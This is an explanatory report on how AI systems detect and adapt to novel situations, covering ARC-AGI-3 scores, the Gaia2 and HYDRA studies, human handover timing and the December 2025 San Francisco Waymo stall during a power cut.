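What is novel to a system depends mostly on its training, but also on assumptions from other sources. In NovPhy, some assumptions came from the supplied trajectory tool, which further training of the network would not have corrected. A language-model agent likewise depends on software tools, instructions and memory settings that its developers chose. Any of these can contain an assumption that fails, however broad the model's training.

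Dietterich's view that foundation models can represent nearly everything their designers know about gives the claim about coverage some support. But nobody can list everything that deployment will bring, so nobody can calculate how much of it the training covers. Some facts are too local to appear in training data, such as the hour when fog clears from a particular valley. Rules can change, for example when a commander forbids flights below a certain height for one day. Some events happen after training ends, such as the arrival of a new type of drone.

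Defenders of the argument can reply that a model doesn't need to have trained on these facts. The navigator can mention the fog in the chat, developers can connect the model to current orders and a search engine, and the next version can train on recent events. This reply is good when somebody knows the fact and realises that the model needs it, but weaker for sudden, unannounced changes. A search engine can supply information about fog only if the system searches for it, and a new version will arrive too late for a team in the middle of a mission.

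If nobody supplies the missing information, the system's performance depends on its ability to work things out for itself. ARC-AGI-3 is the best-known current test of this ability.

### Unfamiliar games: ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It has 135 handmade, turn-based games that come without instructions. Players have to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People with no preparation solved all of the games.

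The scoring rewards efficiency, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains. The standard of comparison for each game is the second-best of ten people playing it for the first time. On each level, the score is

(human actions / AI actions)²

with a maximum of 1. An AI system that needs 100 actions where the person needed 10 therefore scores 1%. Later levels count for more. Because of the squared formula, a low score can mean that a system failed or that it succeeded slowly.

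In the launch results, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest at 0.37%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25%. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 used a harness (software that connects a model to a task) that engineers had built by hand for a particular game. According to The Decoder, it scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The engineers' strategies did not carry over to the unfamiliar game.

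ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 attempts by two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The models often noticed what a control did but failed to use that knowledge. In one game, Opus 4.7 found within six moves that one control rotated a container and another dipped it in paint, but it never worked out that it should turn the container the right way before dipping it.

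Broad training sometimes hurt performance. The models repeatedly treated an unfamiliar game as one they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger or Pong, and wasted moves following rules that did not apply. More training data adds useful knowledge, but it also adds familiar cases that a new situation may resemble only on the surface.

Success on one level could also hide a model's misunderstanding of the game from an observer who saw only the result. In another game, Opus 4.7 wrongly concluded that a click teleports its character, but it still completed the first level in 37 actions because that level happened to allow the error. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them, but the model kept clicking on targets and never recovered.

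The analysis is limited because ARC Prize used AI programs to find the failures, though a person checked the findings. ARC Prize also had to run GPT-5.5 in a special mode to get descriptions of its reasoning, so those descriptions may not fully match the official runs.

Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) records a score of 30.16% for that model on 24 July, up from the previous best of 7.8% by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra reached 62.7% on the standard harness in September. Astra turned its observations into short logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves. It used the effects of individual actions to build a usable model of the game, which earlier models had mostly failed to do.

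Astra scored 99.9% with a harness called the Provider Adapter. The standard harness carries forward notes the model selects, while the Provider Adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that reports wrongly compared the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness.

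The harness also affects how well a model handles new situations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol, when set to retain its reasoning and condense its history, solved all six levels of the container game that had defeated Opus 4.7. Its overall score with these settings was 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That is nearly five times 7.8%, but OpenAI's title refers to a tripling, so the two scores may not be directly comparable. Still, a team that uses the wrong memory settings may find its model much worse at handling new situations than the published scores suggest.

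Later models' scores vary widely. On ARC Prize's list of results, GPT-6.1 Sol scores 96.37%. Claude Sonnet 5.5, dated 28 September, scores 72.44%, but xAI's Grok 4.7, dated a week earlier, scores only 10.05%. Astra's entry is 99.95%, which matches its Provider Adapter result, so these figures should not be compared with the 62.7%.

### Did the test stay novel?

If the newer models were already familiar with this kind of game, these gains don't support the claim that systems can work things out on the spot. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The company could have trained it on similar puzzles without using the actual games. There is no proof that it did, and Anthropic has not explained the gain.

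On Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game built from common mechanics before making its first move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data specific to this type of game.

Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that one weak result may be an isolated setback. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games while doing far worse overall. Ning later said that Opus 5 had made broader but smaller gains on Witness too. Both accounts may be partly right. According to The Decoder, Kamradt thinks that judging how broad the gain is would require detailed results from more unfamiliar tasks.

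If targeted training explains part of the improvement, then developers can extend coverage quickly once they know what to cover, which partly supports the argument from broad training. But the improvement is then weaker evidence that models can handle situations nobody prepared them for.

ARC-AGI-3 is also easier than many deployments in ways that do not depend on training. The games do not advance while the model thinks, and the score counts actions but not thinking time. A wrong move reduces efficiency but damages nothing outside the game. Because there are no instructions, it is also obvious that the player has to explore. A drone pilot program would have to discover in flight that its old rules had stopped working, and it could not safely try out every control.

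### When the environment changes during the task

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) removes one of these advantages, because its environment keeps changing while the model is thinking. The benchmark simulates a smartphone with 12 apps, including email, a calendar and a taxi service. Agents receive tasks such as arranging a meeting, and messages or other events arrive as they work. There are 1,120 scenarios, and a program checks every action that changes the environment against a correct solution.

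OpenAI's GPT-5, set to reason at length, had the best overall score, at 42.1%. It passed 79.6% of the search tasks and 69.2% of those that required a long series of actions, but only 40.4% of those where it had to adapt to changes. One version of Claude 4 Sonnet did slightly better on the adaptation tasks, at 42.1%. Human annotators could solve every task, though they took longer than the models, partly because of their interface.

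The adaptation tasks contain less novelty than their name suggests. In one example, the user tells the agent in advance to update the calendar if a friend proposes another time, so the friend's message is a change the agent already has instructions for. The poor scores show that agents had trouble following events even with such instructions.

Another set of tasks is closer to novelty in the sense of a violated assumption. Froger and colleagues made software tools fail at random, changed the form of the commands the tools accept, and added irrelevant events such as spam. GPT-5 passed 35.4% of these tasks, compared with an average of about 48% on the five basic sets. The researchers applied the disturbances to a smaller selection of scenarios, so the difference is only a rough estimate of how much the disturbances reduced performance.

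Working things out on the spot can take too long when a task has a deadline. When GPT-5 reasoned at length, it passed none of the tasks with deadlines because it ran out of time, although the extra reasoning helped it with other tasks. When the researchers stopped the simulated clock during its reasoning, it passed 34.4%. The same change raised Claude 4 Sonnet's pass rate from 8.1% to 26.7%.

The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores do not show how GPT-6 Astra or its contemporaries would perform. Faster models could meet more of the deadlines, and the researchers suggest that agents should save long reasoning for the cases that need it. To do this, an agent must recognise those cases from the first few signs of change. If it mistakes a new situation for a routine one, it will answer quickly and may be wrong.

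## Detecting novelty and adapting to it

Some novelty detectors compare each input with the training data and score how much it differs. Others compare the outcome of an action with the system's prediction. After detecting a novelty, a system may also characterise it (work out what has changed) and accommodate it (regain performance).

### Comparing an input with the training data

The simplest detector applies the earlier test for observation novelty to the training data. It measures how far a new input q is from the closest training example:

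A(q) = min d(q, x), over all x in the training data

Here d is the dissimilarity measure, and the detector reports q as novel if A(q) is above a threshold. Ideally, a photograph of a leaf would be far from every photograph of an insect.

A good d is hard to find for images. Developers can compare the features that a trained network extracts from them, but Dietterich describes an experiment in which this failed. The network was trained on 80 categories of image, and the researchers added 20 that were not in its training data. They scored each detector by how often it rated a random novel image as stranger than a random familiar one, so guessing would give 0.5. Two detectors using the network's features scored 0.51 and 0.44. A network learns features that separate its known categories, and these may not separate the known categories from anything else.

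The classifier's highest raw score worked better, at 0.72. It keeps information that is lost when scores are converted to probabilities. In the earlier example, highest scores of 4 and −6 both became 94%.

Dietterich attributes a low score to a lack of familiar features. The classifier would still label an elephant with wings as an elephant, because it responds to the familiar features and not to the wings. An ordinary elephant partly hidden behind a tree could cause a false alarm. On several larger tests, this kind of detector scored between 0.73 and 0.91, so even at its best it ranked about one pair in eleven in the wrong order.

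Another method trains a network to reproduce its own input. In a self-driving van from 1992, a network predicted a steering angle from the camera image and also reconstructed the image. If the reconstruction was poor, the road was probably unlike those in training, and the steering angle was less trustworthy.

All these detectors miss changes that don't affect how the input looks. For example, a missile launcher may look the same after its range increases, and a slingshot may look the same under stronger gravity.

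### Comparing what happened with what was expected

A system that predicts the results of its actions can detect some of these hidden changes. If e_i is the state it expected at step i and o_i is the state it observed, it can add up the differences:

C = Σ γ^i ‖o_i − e_i‖

The bars stand for the distance between the two states. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight because small prediction errors accumulate. C is zero when the predictions are perfect. The system flags possible novelty when C exceeds a threshold, which has to allow for ordinary noise.

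This method detects a change only after something has gone wrong, and the first sign of a longer missile range may be the loss of an aircraft. It also covers only the variables that the system compares, and it can miss an error that somebody else has corrected. Dietterich gives the example of a car that must stay two metres from pedestrians. If a pedestrian sees the car and jumps out of the way, the car measures more than two metres and records no problem. The same could happen in a human-machine team if people correct the machine's mistakes without reporting them.

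### How HYDRA repairs its model

Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues (2023), in *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds*, describe HYDRA, an agent that plans with an explicit model of its environment and changes the model when its predictions fail. It works in a cycle:

1. HYDRA combines its observations with assumptions about things it cannot observe, such as the strength of gravity.
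2. It searches for a series of actions that should reach the goal, and the model predicts the result of each.
3. It carries out the plan and records what happens.
4. It calculates C. If C is below the threshold, it keeps the model.
5. If C is above the threshold, it tries small changes to the model's assumptions. For each one, it recalculates what the model would have predicted and checks whether C falls. It continues until C is below the threshold.
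6. It plans again with the repaired model.

Ordinary replanning, which leaves out the fifth step, works if a plan failed because of a gust of wind or a bad sensor reading. But if the model is wrong, every new plan contains the same error.

In the earlier shot at a pig 10 metres up, the formula gives the bird's height when it reaches the pig as 20 − g. With g set to 10, the model predicts a hit. If gravity has risen to 15, the bird arrives at 5 metres, which is 5 metres below the prediction. Raising g in the model to 11 reduces this error to 4 metres, and after five such steps the error is gone.

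A launch speed of about 16.3 metres per second, instead of 20, would also explain the low shot. The agent can rule this out if it compares times as well as heights, because a slower bird would take 1.7 seconds instead of 1.4 to reach the pig. If it compares only heights, it needs another way to choose between the explanations. HYDRA prefers one large change to several small ones, and if two repairs fit equally well, it takes the one that alters the model less.

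A repair such as "gravity is now 15" is easy for a person to read, which Mohan and colleagues consider a major advantage. However, HYDRA can only make repairs that its designers have provided for. In *Learning to Operate in Open Worlds by Adapting Planning Models*, Piotrowski, Stern and colleagues (2023) therefore claim quick adaptation for only one class of novelties.

Mohan and colleagues also assume that each trial contains only one novelty, which begins between attempts at the task and then persists. They argue that independent faults rarely occur together. This is reasonable for mechanical failures, but less so in a conflict, where an enemy may change several things at once.

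### Coltrane and the neurosymbolic agent

Holder and colleagues summarise two other agents from the SAIL-ON programme. Like HYDRA, Coltrane looks for the smallest changes to its model that explain its observations, but it finds them by program synthesis, in which software writes or edits code. In principle, this lets it add a new rule where HYDRA would adjust an existing value. Coltrane also uses Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible sequences of moves, to revise its rules of thumb about which moves are promising. This is useful because a change in Monopoly rents, for example, changes which properties are worth buying.

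The neurosymbolic architecture by Goel and colleagues combines neural networks with explicit rules. It starts to adapt when events differ from what its planner predicted. It can then use reinforcement learning, so it may find a working action by trial and error even if its planner cannot. Trial and error usually takes many more attempts than repairing a model.

Coltrane's developers tested it on Monopoly and a shooting game, while HYDRA and the neurosymbolic agent both played a version of Minecraft. These tests don't show which approach is best.

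### Monopoly with hidden changes

A simpler agent did well in SAIL-ON's Monopoly tests. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes the agent, which was designed to look only one move ahead because a single roll of the dice can ruin a longer plan. For each possible move, it adds up the value of its property, its expected rent income and payments, and its chances of completing a colour set. It rejects moves that risk bankruptcy.

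The calculation uses the game's current settings, such as rents and dice probabilities, and the agent updates its values for them when they change. It can read some settings directly from the game but has to infer others, for example by selling a property to see how much it gets or by recording dice rolls.

Independent evaluators ran trials of 100 games against three standard opponents. In each trial they introduced one hidden change and left it in place. Class novelties added new kinds of property or action, attribute novelties altered values such as rents, and representation novelties rearranged the board or the colour sets. A detection counted only if the agent had raised no false alarm before the change.

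| Novelty | Difficulty | Trials with correct detection (%) | Games won (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 76 |
| Class | Easy | 40 | 71 |
| Class | Medium | 47 | 65 |
| Class | Hard | 48 | 29 |
| Attribute | Easy | 90 | 70 |
| Attribute | Medium | 90 | 94 |
| Attribute | Hard | 75 | 62 |
| Representation | Easy | 52 | 75 |
| Representation | Medium | 32 | 78 |
| Representation | Hard | 32 | 82 |

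Hard class novelties removed nearly all of the agent's advantage, since four equally good players would each win 25% of games. The best competing agent detected those novelties half as often, in 24% of trials, but won 43% of the games.

The agent's detection rate was lowest for medium and hard representation novelties, yet it won more games with them than without any novelty. One likely reason is that it reads the current board before each move, so it can play correctly on a rearranged board without reporting a novelty. It may also have noticed novelties more often than the detection rate shows, because one early false alarm disqualified a trial.

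A change can raise an agent's win rate because winning also depends on the opponents. Suppose the evaluators tripled the rent on complete colour sets. The agent would recalculate and pursue those sets, and it would win more often against opponents who kept playing as usual. New rules may also happen to suit the agent's existing strategy. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues could not say which of these explains the 94%, or what caused the 29%, because the evaluators withheld the details of the novelties.

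### HYDRA in a military simulator

Chao, Piotrowski and colleagues adapted HYDRA for the US Navy in *Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World*. One planner controls several aircraft that must destroy a ground target and avoid surface-to-air missiles. Each test was a campaign of 20 battles, with a novelty introduced in one battle chosen at random. The baseline was the same planner without detection or repair.

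HYDRA could no longer compare every step with its prediction. Several aircraft act at once in this simulator, and time runs continuously, so the intermediate states in the plan may never occur exactly. The researchers therefore compared only the final state of each battle with the expected one, and gave extra weight to the loss of an aircraft. Checking every variable would have taken too long, so they also chose by hand which assumptions HYDRA could repair, including missile range, the toughness of enemy installations and the location of bad weather.

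The table shows results after the novelty appears in the high-fidelity simulator, which includes a lot of noise and randomness. The detection and false-alarm rates are for HYDRA.

| Novelty | Target destroyed, baseline (%) | Target destroyed, HYDRA (%) | Aircraft survival, baseline (%) | Aircraft survival, HYDRA (%) | Detection (%) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer missile range | 0 | 9 | 0 | 64 | 100 | 22 |
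| Tougher target | 0 | 64 | 100 | 93 | 100 | 17 |
| Severe weather | 0 | 71 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 0 |

In another condition, the aircraft had to avoid hitting an object near the target. The baseline destroyed that object in every battle after the change, whereas HYDRA destroyed it in 5% of them. HYDRA learned of the problem from a simulated news report after destroying the object, and from then on it correctly aborted the mission.

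HYDRA clearly did better than a planner that never adapts, but detecting a change did not ensure that it recovered. When missiles had a longer range, it detected the change every time and saved many of the aircraft, but rarely destroyed the target. In a simpler simulator with less randomness, it found a new route after one repair and destroyed the target every time, though only 50% of aircraft survived. Aircraft sometimes still entered missile range, where they had an even chance of dodging. HYDRA's model did not include chance, so no repair could account for a battle in which one aircraft was lost and another got through.

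HYDRA also did worse than the baseline in ordinary conditions. Before the novelty, the baseline always destroyed the target, but HYDRA did so only 78% of the time in the missile-range campaigns and 83% in the tougher-target campaigns. These shortfalls of 22 and 17 percentage points equal its false-alarm rates. HYDRA may have flagged bad luck in a battle as novelty, or false alarms may have led to worse plans. Chao and colleagues acknowledge that their model did not yet cover all of the simulator's normal variation.

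Repairs in the simpler simulator took 7 to 74 seconds of computing, but HYDRA could start a repair only after a battle had ended. That is too late to help the first aircraft that meets the longer-range missile.

### Adapting with the wrong explanation

HYDRA sometimes recovered even though its explanation was wrong. In the simpler simulator, the researchers had enemy jets patrol a different area or added a more advanced jet. Friendly aircraft were shot down and the target survived, which also happened when missile range increased, so HYDRA often extended the missile range in its model. The new route kept further from the missile site and also happened to avoid the jets.

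This fits two lessons that Holder and colleagues draw from SAIL-ON as a whole. Agents' performance after a novelty did not depend directly on how accurately they detected it, and characterising the novelty did not significantly help them adapt. Some agents did not need to adapt, and investigating a change takes time away from the task.

More recent evidence suggests that characterisation can matter a great deal. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models as agents that work through a computer's command line. An automated system took a successful solution to a task, identified an assumption behind it, and changed the environment to make that assumption false. For example, it could make a folder read-only when the solution needed to write to it. The task stayed the same, and nobody told the agent about the change.

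On the main set of 140 task pairs, the average success rate fell from 84% to 53%. Telling the agents in the instructions what had changed, but not how to respond, recovered about 72% of the lost performance.

GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognised that something was wrong in about 80% of attempts. GPT-5.5 went on to diagnose the cause in 79% of attempts, compared with 55% for Grok-4.20, and completed 75% of the altered tasks, compared with 36%. Weaker models more often repeated an approach that had already failed. Grok-4.20 was also weaker on the unaltered tasks, so diagnosis probably doesn't explain the whole gap in completion. The recognition and diagnosis figures also depend on an AI judge, which decided which stage each attempt had reached.

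The choice of tests explains part of the disagreement with SAIL-ON. Singh and colleagues kept only changes that made the original solution fail, so an agent could seldom succeed by carrying on as before. The word "characterisation" also means different things in the two sets of tests. In SAIL-ON's final phase, agents had to name the type of novelty, such as "goal" or "event". Such a label gives an agent little to act on compared with a specific finding, such as that a folder is read-only.

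Training can also improve adaptation. Singh and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on a set of tasks, half of which had altered environments. It passed 28% of new altered tasks, compared with 11% after the same amount of training on unaltered tasks alone. The two versions did about equally well on unaltered tasks. This approach did not require a separate novelty detector.

### What a human teammate needs to know

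An agent working alone does not need to detect and characterise novelty if it performs well anyway. In a team, however, people plan their work around what the machine does. If an AI pilot flies a wider route because missile range has increased, but does not report why, the navigator may mistake the detour for a fault and order the pilot back. People cannot respond to a change that only the machine can observe unless the machine reports it.

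A bare warning that something is new gives people a reason to check, but no idea where to look. A specific explanation is more useful if it is right. The wrong explanation that enemy jets were longer-range missiles worked for HYDRA's own route. But if HYDRA reported it to a commander, the commander might send a second aircraft just outside the supposed missile range, straight into the jets, and lose it.

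People may also be able to correct the machine. A commander who has heard about the jets over the radio could reject the repair and supply the real cause. The gain from disclosure in Singh and colleagues' experiment suggests that this could help a lot, but their agents received an exact description before they started, and a teammate's message during a mission may be late or vague.

Machines arguably should not report every novelty, because each report takes up teammates' attention and some will be false alarms. Teammates need not know about a repainted cart or a slightly stronger air current if the machine handles it and behaves as before. Reports are most valuable when the change affects what the machine will do next or what its teammates should do. These arguments are based on how the systems work, because none of the tests of HYDRA, the Monopoly agent or the command-line agents included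 a human teammate.

If the machine reports a change, it should give its evidence along with its explanation. A commander who is told only "Missile range has increased" may accept HYDRA's repair. Adding "We lost an aircraft here, outside the known missile range" would help the commander consider other explanations, such as jets.

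## Handing novel cases to a person

Designers who expect an AI system to meet cases it can't handle often plan for it to pass those cases to a person. An insect classifier can send doubtful photographs to an entomologist, and a driverless taxi can ask a remote operator whether to cross a junction. The machine keeps the routine work, and the person supplies the general knowledge that it lacks. The plan depends on four premises:

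1. The machine notices the novelty in time.
2. A person is available.
3. The person can grasp the situation quickly.
4. The person still has the skill and authority to act.

The entomologist can take a week over a photograph. Many team tasks have a deadline, however, and every stage of the handover uses up some of the time:

t_notice + t_wait + t_grasp + t_act ≤ t_harm

Here t_harm is the time from the first sign of trouble until harm occurs. If a car travels at 20 metres per second and its sensors detect an obstacle 100 metres ahead, all four stages have to fit into five seconds.

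### Noticing the novelty

Because novelty is rare, even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can raise many more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose that 1 case in 1,000 is novel, and that a detector catches 95% of novel cases and raises a false alarm in 2% of ordinary ones. In 100,000 cases:

- 100 are novel, and the detector catches 95 of them.
- 99,900 are ordinary, and the detector raises a false alarm in 1,998 of them.

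That makes 2,093 alarms, of which 95 are correct, so an alarm raises the probability of novelty from 0.1% to about 4.5%. But the person who answers the alarms sees 21 false ones for every real one, and may learn to dismiss them without looking closely. If the false-alarm rate were 0.1%, about half of the alarms would be correct, but this requires a stricter threshold, which usually makes the detector miss more novelties.

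The proportion of alarms that are correct also depends on how common novel cases are. During an event that makes 1 case in 10 novel, the same detector would be right in about 84% of its alarms. Someone who has spent months dismissing alarms would then have to start believing them, although each would look the same as before. The main clue would be that alarms were arriving about five times as often.

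Some novel situations never trigger an alarm. *Requirements for Recognition and Rapid Response to Unfamiliar Events* (Wray, Jones and Laird, 2025) gives the example of a vehicle near an active volcano whose sensors cannot distinguish lava from rocks. The vehicle would plan a route around the lava as if the lava were rock, and nothing would prompt it to ask for help.

Wray and colleagues list eight requirements for an agent that meets something outside its design when time and knowledge are short:

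- It should generally survive in places where a single failure could destroy it.
- It should cope with actions that it cannot undo.
- It should handle long tasks with several goals, which may conflict.
- It should make up for what its sensors cannot see.
- It should learn new strategies and change old ones as the world changes.
- It should react fast when it has to, and think for longer when it can.
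- It should carry on with its mission the first time it meets the situation.
- It should improve after only a few such encounters.

They find that no existing method meets all eight. Careful replanning can take too long, and a drone that flies home whenever it meets something strange abandons its mission. Some robots replan until a time limit runs out and then switch to a fixed response. This comes close, but designers set the limit in advance, and it may not suit the emergency. Wray and colleagues propose that agents make quick, general judgements about a situation, such as how urgent it is and how much control they have over it, and use these to choose a response. They have not built such an agent.

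Their requirements are for an agent acting alone, but urgency matters just as much when the agent can call a person. A machine that detects a novel situation but doesn't estimate how long it has to respond may ask for help that can't arrive in time.

### When every machine asks at once

Suppose a company has 1,000 vehicles, and each one asks for help once every 100 minutes. That makes 10 requests a minute. If the company has 10 operators who spend 30 seconds on each request, they can answer 20 a minute, so they are busy only half the time.

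Now suppose that an unexpected event affects the whole city and each vehicle requests help every 5 minutes. The operators receive 200 requests a minute and can still answer only 20, so the backlog grows by 180 a minute. The company would need 100 operators to keep up.

The backlog grows more slowly as vehicles stop, because a waiting vehicle sends no new requests. It levels off when only 100 vehicles are moving. Each sends a request every 5 minutes, which makes 20 requests a minute, as many as the operators can answer. The other 900 vehicles are stopped, and each waits about 45 minutes for an answer. Over three-quarters of the fleet has stopped after ten minutes.

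The staffing was more than enough for ordinary days. It failed because it relied on requests being independent, so that few vehicles would usually need help at once. A novel event in the shared environment breaks that assumption, and copies of the same software are likely to have trouble with the same situations.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo runs driverless taxis in the city. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant and wait for the answer before proceeding.

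The most detailed account is Waymo's own January filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (Waymo, 2026). Waymo stated that some traffic signals were out by noon and that its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose well above their usual volume and replies slowed, leaving some cars stationary at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

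Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition of needing outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. The county's transportation authority (SFCTA) and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both put the number of stalled robotaxis at more than 1,500, apparently by counting each stop as a separate vehicle.

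According to SFCTA's account of a city hearing in March 2026, stalled Waymo cars also delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation.

City staff who tried to report the problem also had to wait. The Voice of San Francisco reports that they called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor resorted to texting Waymo's chief executive. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) quotes his 5:46 p.m. message, in which he told her that a car was blocking a fire truck.

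### How well the queue example fits

The power cut resembles the example in the most important respect, because one event made many cars request help at once and the assistants fell behind. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a spike in requests that created a backlog. The confirmation checks, which the company had introduced as a precaution during early deployment, had worked in smaller outages.

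Waymo's fleet did not stop as completely as the imaginary one. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, and the trouble began about five hours after the first signals failed. Some of the 1,593 stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion and erratic drivers.

The rates needed for a proper comparison are not public. In a post on remote assistance, Waymo (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or one for every 43. That is more assistants per vehicle than the one per hundred in the example, but staffing in December may have been different. At the hearing, Waymo would not say how long stalled cars had obstructed traffic. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of seven companies questioned by Senator Ed Markey disclosed how often their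 assistants intervene.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, speculates in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the way a company manages its queue of cars waiting for help can make delays worse than a staff shortage alone would. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants might have had to free certain cars first. A system that treats each car separately would not identify those cars.

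A competing explanation, reported in CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*, is that the mobile network failed and the cars lost contact with their base. Cars that were completely cut off could not have sent the requests that overloaded the assistants, so the network failure cannot explain the whole backlog. Both problems may have occurred, in different places or at different times.

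The cars had a procedure for dark traffic lights, so the lights were not novel to them, although Waymo's filing calls the circumstances a novel challenge. The organisation around the cars had wrongly assumed it could answer their requests promptly. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the stalling looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The case is therefore good evidence that an event affecting many cars at once can overwhelm the people who back them up, but it does not help much in judging how well machines detect novelty.

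Regulators have since acted on part of the problem. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announces rules, adopted in April, that require companies to answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and to direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order. The 30-second limit does not apply to requests from the cars.

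The California Public Utilities Commission has been slower. Waymo told the commission that the outage raised no safety issue for its current proceeding to address. The *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal the commission issued in September, covers permits, airports and the disclosure of operating areas, but has no section on the outage.

### Grasping the situation

Waymo's assistants mostly had only to say whether a car could cross a junction. In other handovers, a person must work out what is happening before they can do anything useful. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which drew on industrial control rooms. Designers regard operators as unreliable and try to replace them, but leave them the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. Operators must step in when something has gone wrong, after a long period with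 little to do.

Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time, and may have to act on very little information.

People stay better prepared for a job by doing it than by watching a machine do it. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants made navigation decisions using an expert system that offered different levels of automation and then failed. Those who had worked with full automation were slower to decide for themselves after the failure. They had taken in the basic information but understood less of what it meant. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to people passively following the system instead of actively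 working on the problem.

In Endsley's terms, they had kept perception but lost some comprehension. A display with more data might therefore not solve the problem.

Researchers have measured, usually in simulators, how quickly drivers take control of automated cars. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers to take over at 70 miles per hour when nothing was urgent. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds, and were generally slower if they had been reading. At 70 miles per hour, a car covers about 31 metres a second.

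Drivers took over from automated driving faster when the situation was more urgent, according to *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies by Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues. They were also faster when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, and slower when they were holding a phone or another device.

These figures mostly measure how long a driver takes to start steering or braking, not how long it takes to regain good control. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), a simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steady the car's position in its lane.

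Takeover times could be longer in a novel situation than in these experiments, where drivers usually received a clear signal and already knew how to drive. Drivers also got faster with practice within a single experiment, so a person's first takeover in unfamiliar conditions may be slower than average. A remote assistant must also rely on what the car transmits. Axios reports that network delays varied between companies, which apparently decide for themselves how much delay is safe.

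### Keeping the skill and the authority

Bainbridge argued that skills deteriorate when people don't use them, so an experienced operator may no longer be skilled at controlling a process after years of monitoring it. The first operators of an automated plant can draw on what they learned by running it manually, but their successors may never have run it that way. Automation that fails very rarely may therefore require the most training, because operators get almost no practice on the job. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations* raises the same concern about ships. Operators who become complacent process less of the raw information, and over time they may lose the skill to regain manual control.

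Some skills fade more than others. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft fairly well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without the navigation display and recognising instrument failures. A novel event is likely to require these mental skills, so a pilot who still flies smoothly by hand may be less prepared than they appear.

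A skilled person also needs a way to control the machine. San Francisco's deputy fire chief said at the March hearing that remote operators sometimes cannot move a stalled car, so firefighters have to do it. Manual overrides for public safety staff may also have failed on 4 July 2026, when crowds gathered for fireworks and Waymo cars contributed to gridlock. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) quotes a letter from the mayor citing reports that the overrides had not worked as designed, but the letter does not establish what went wrong.

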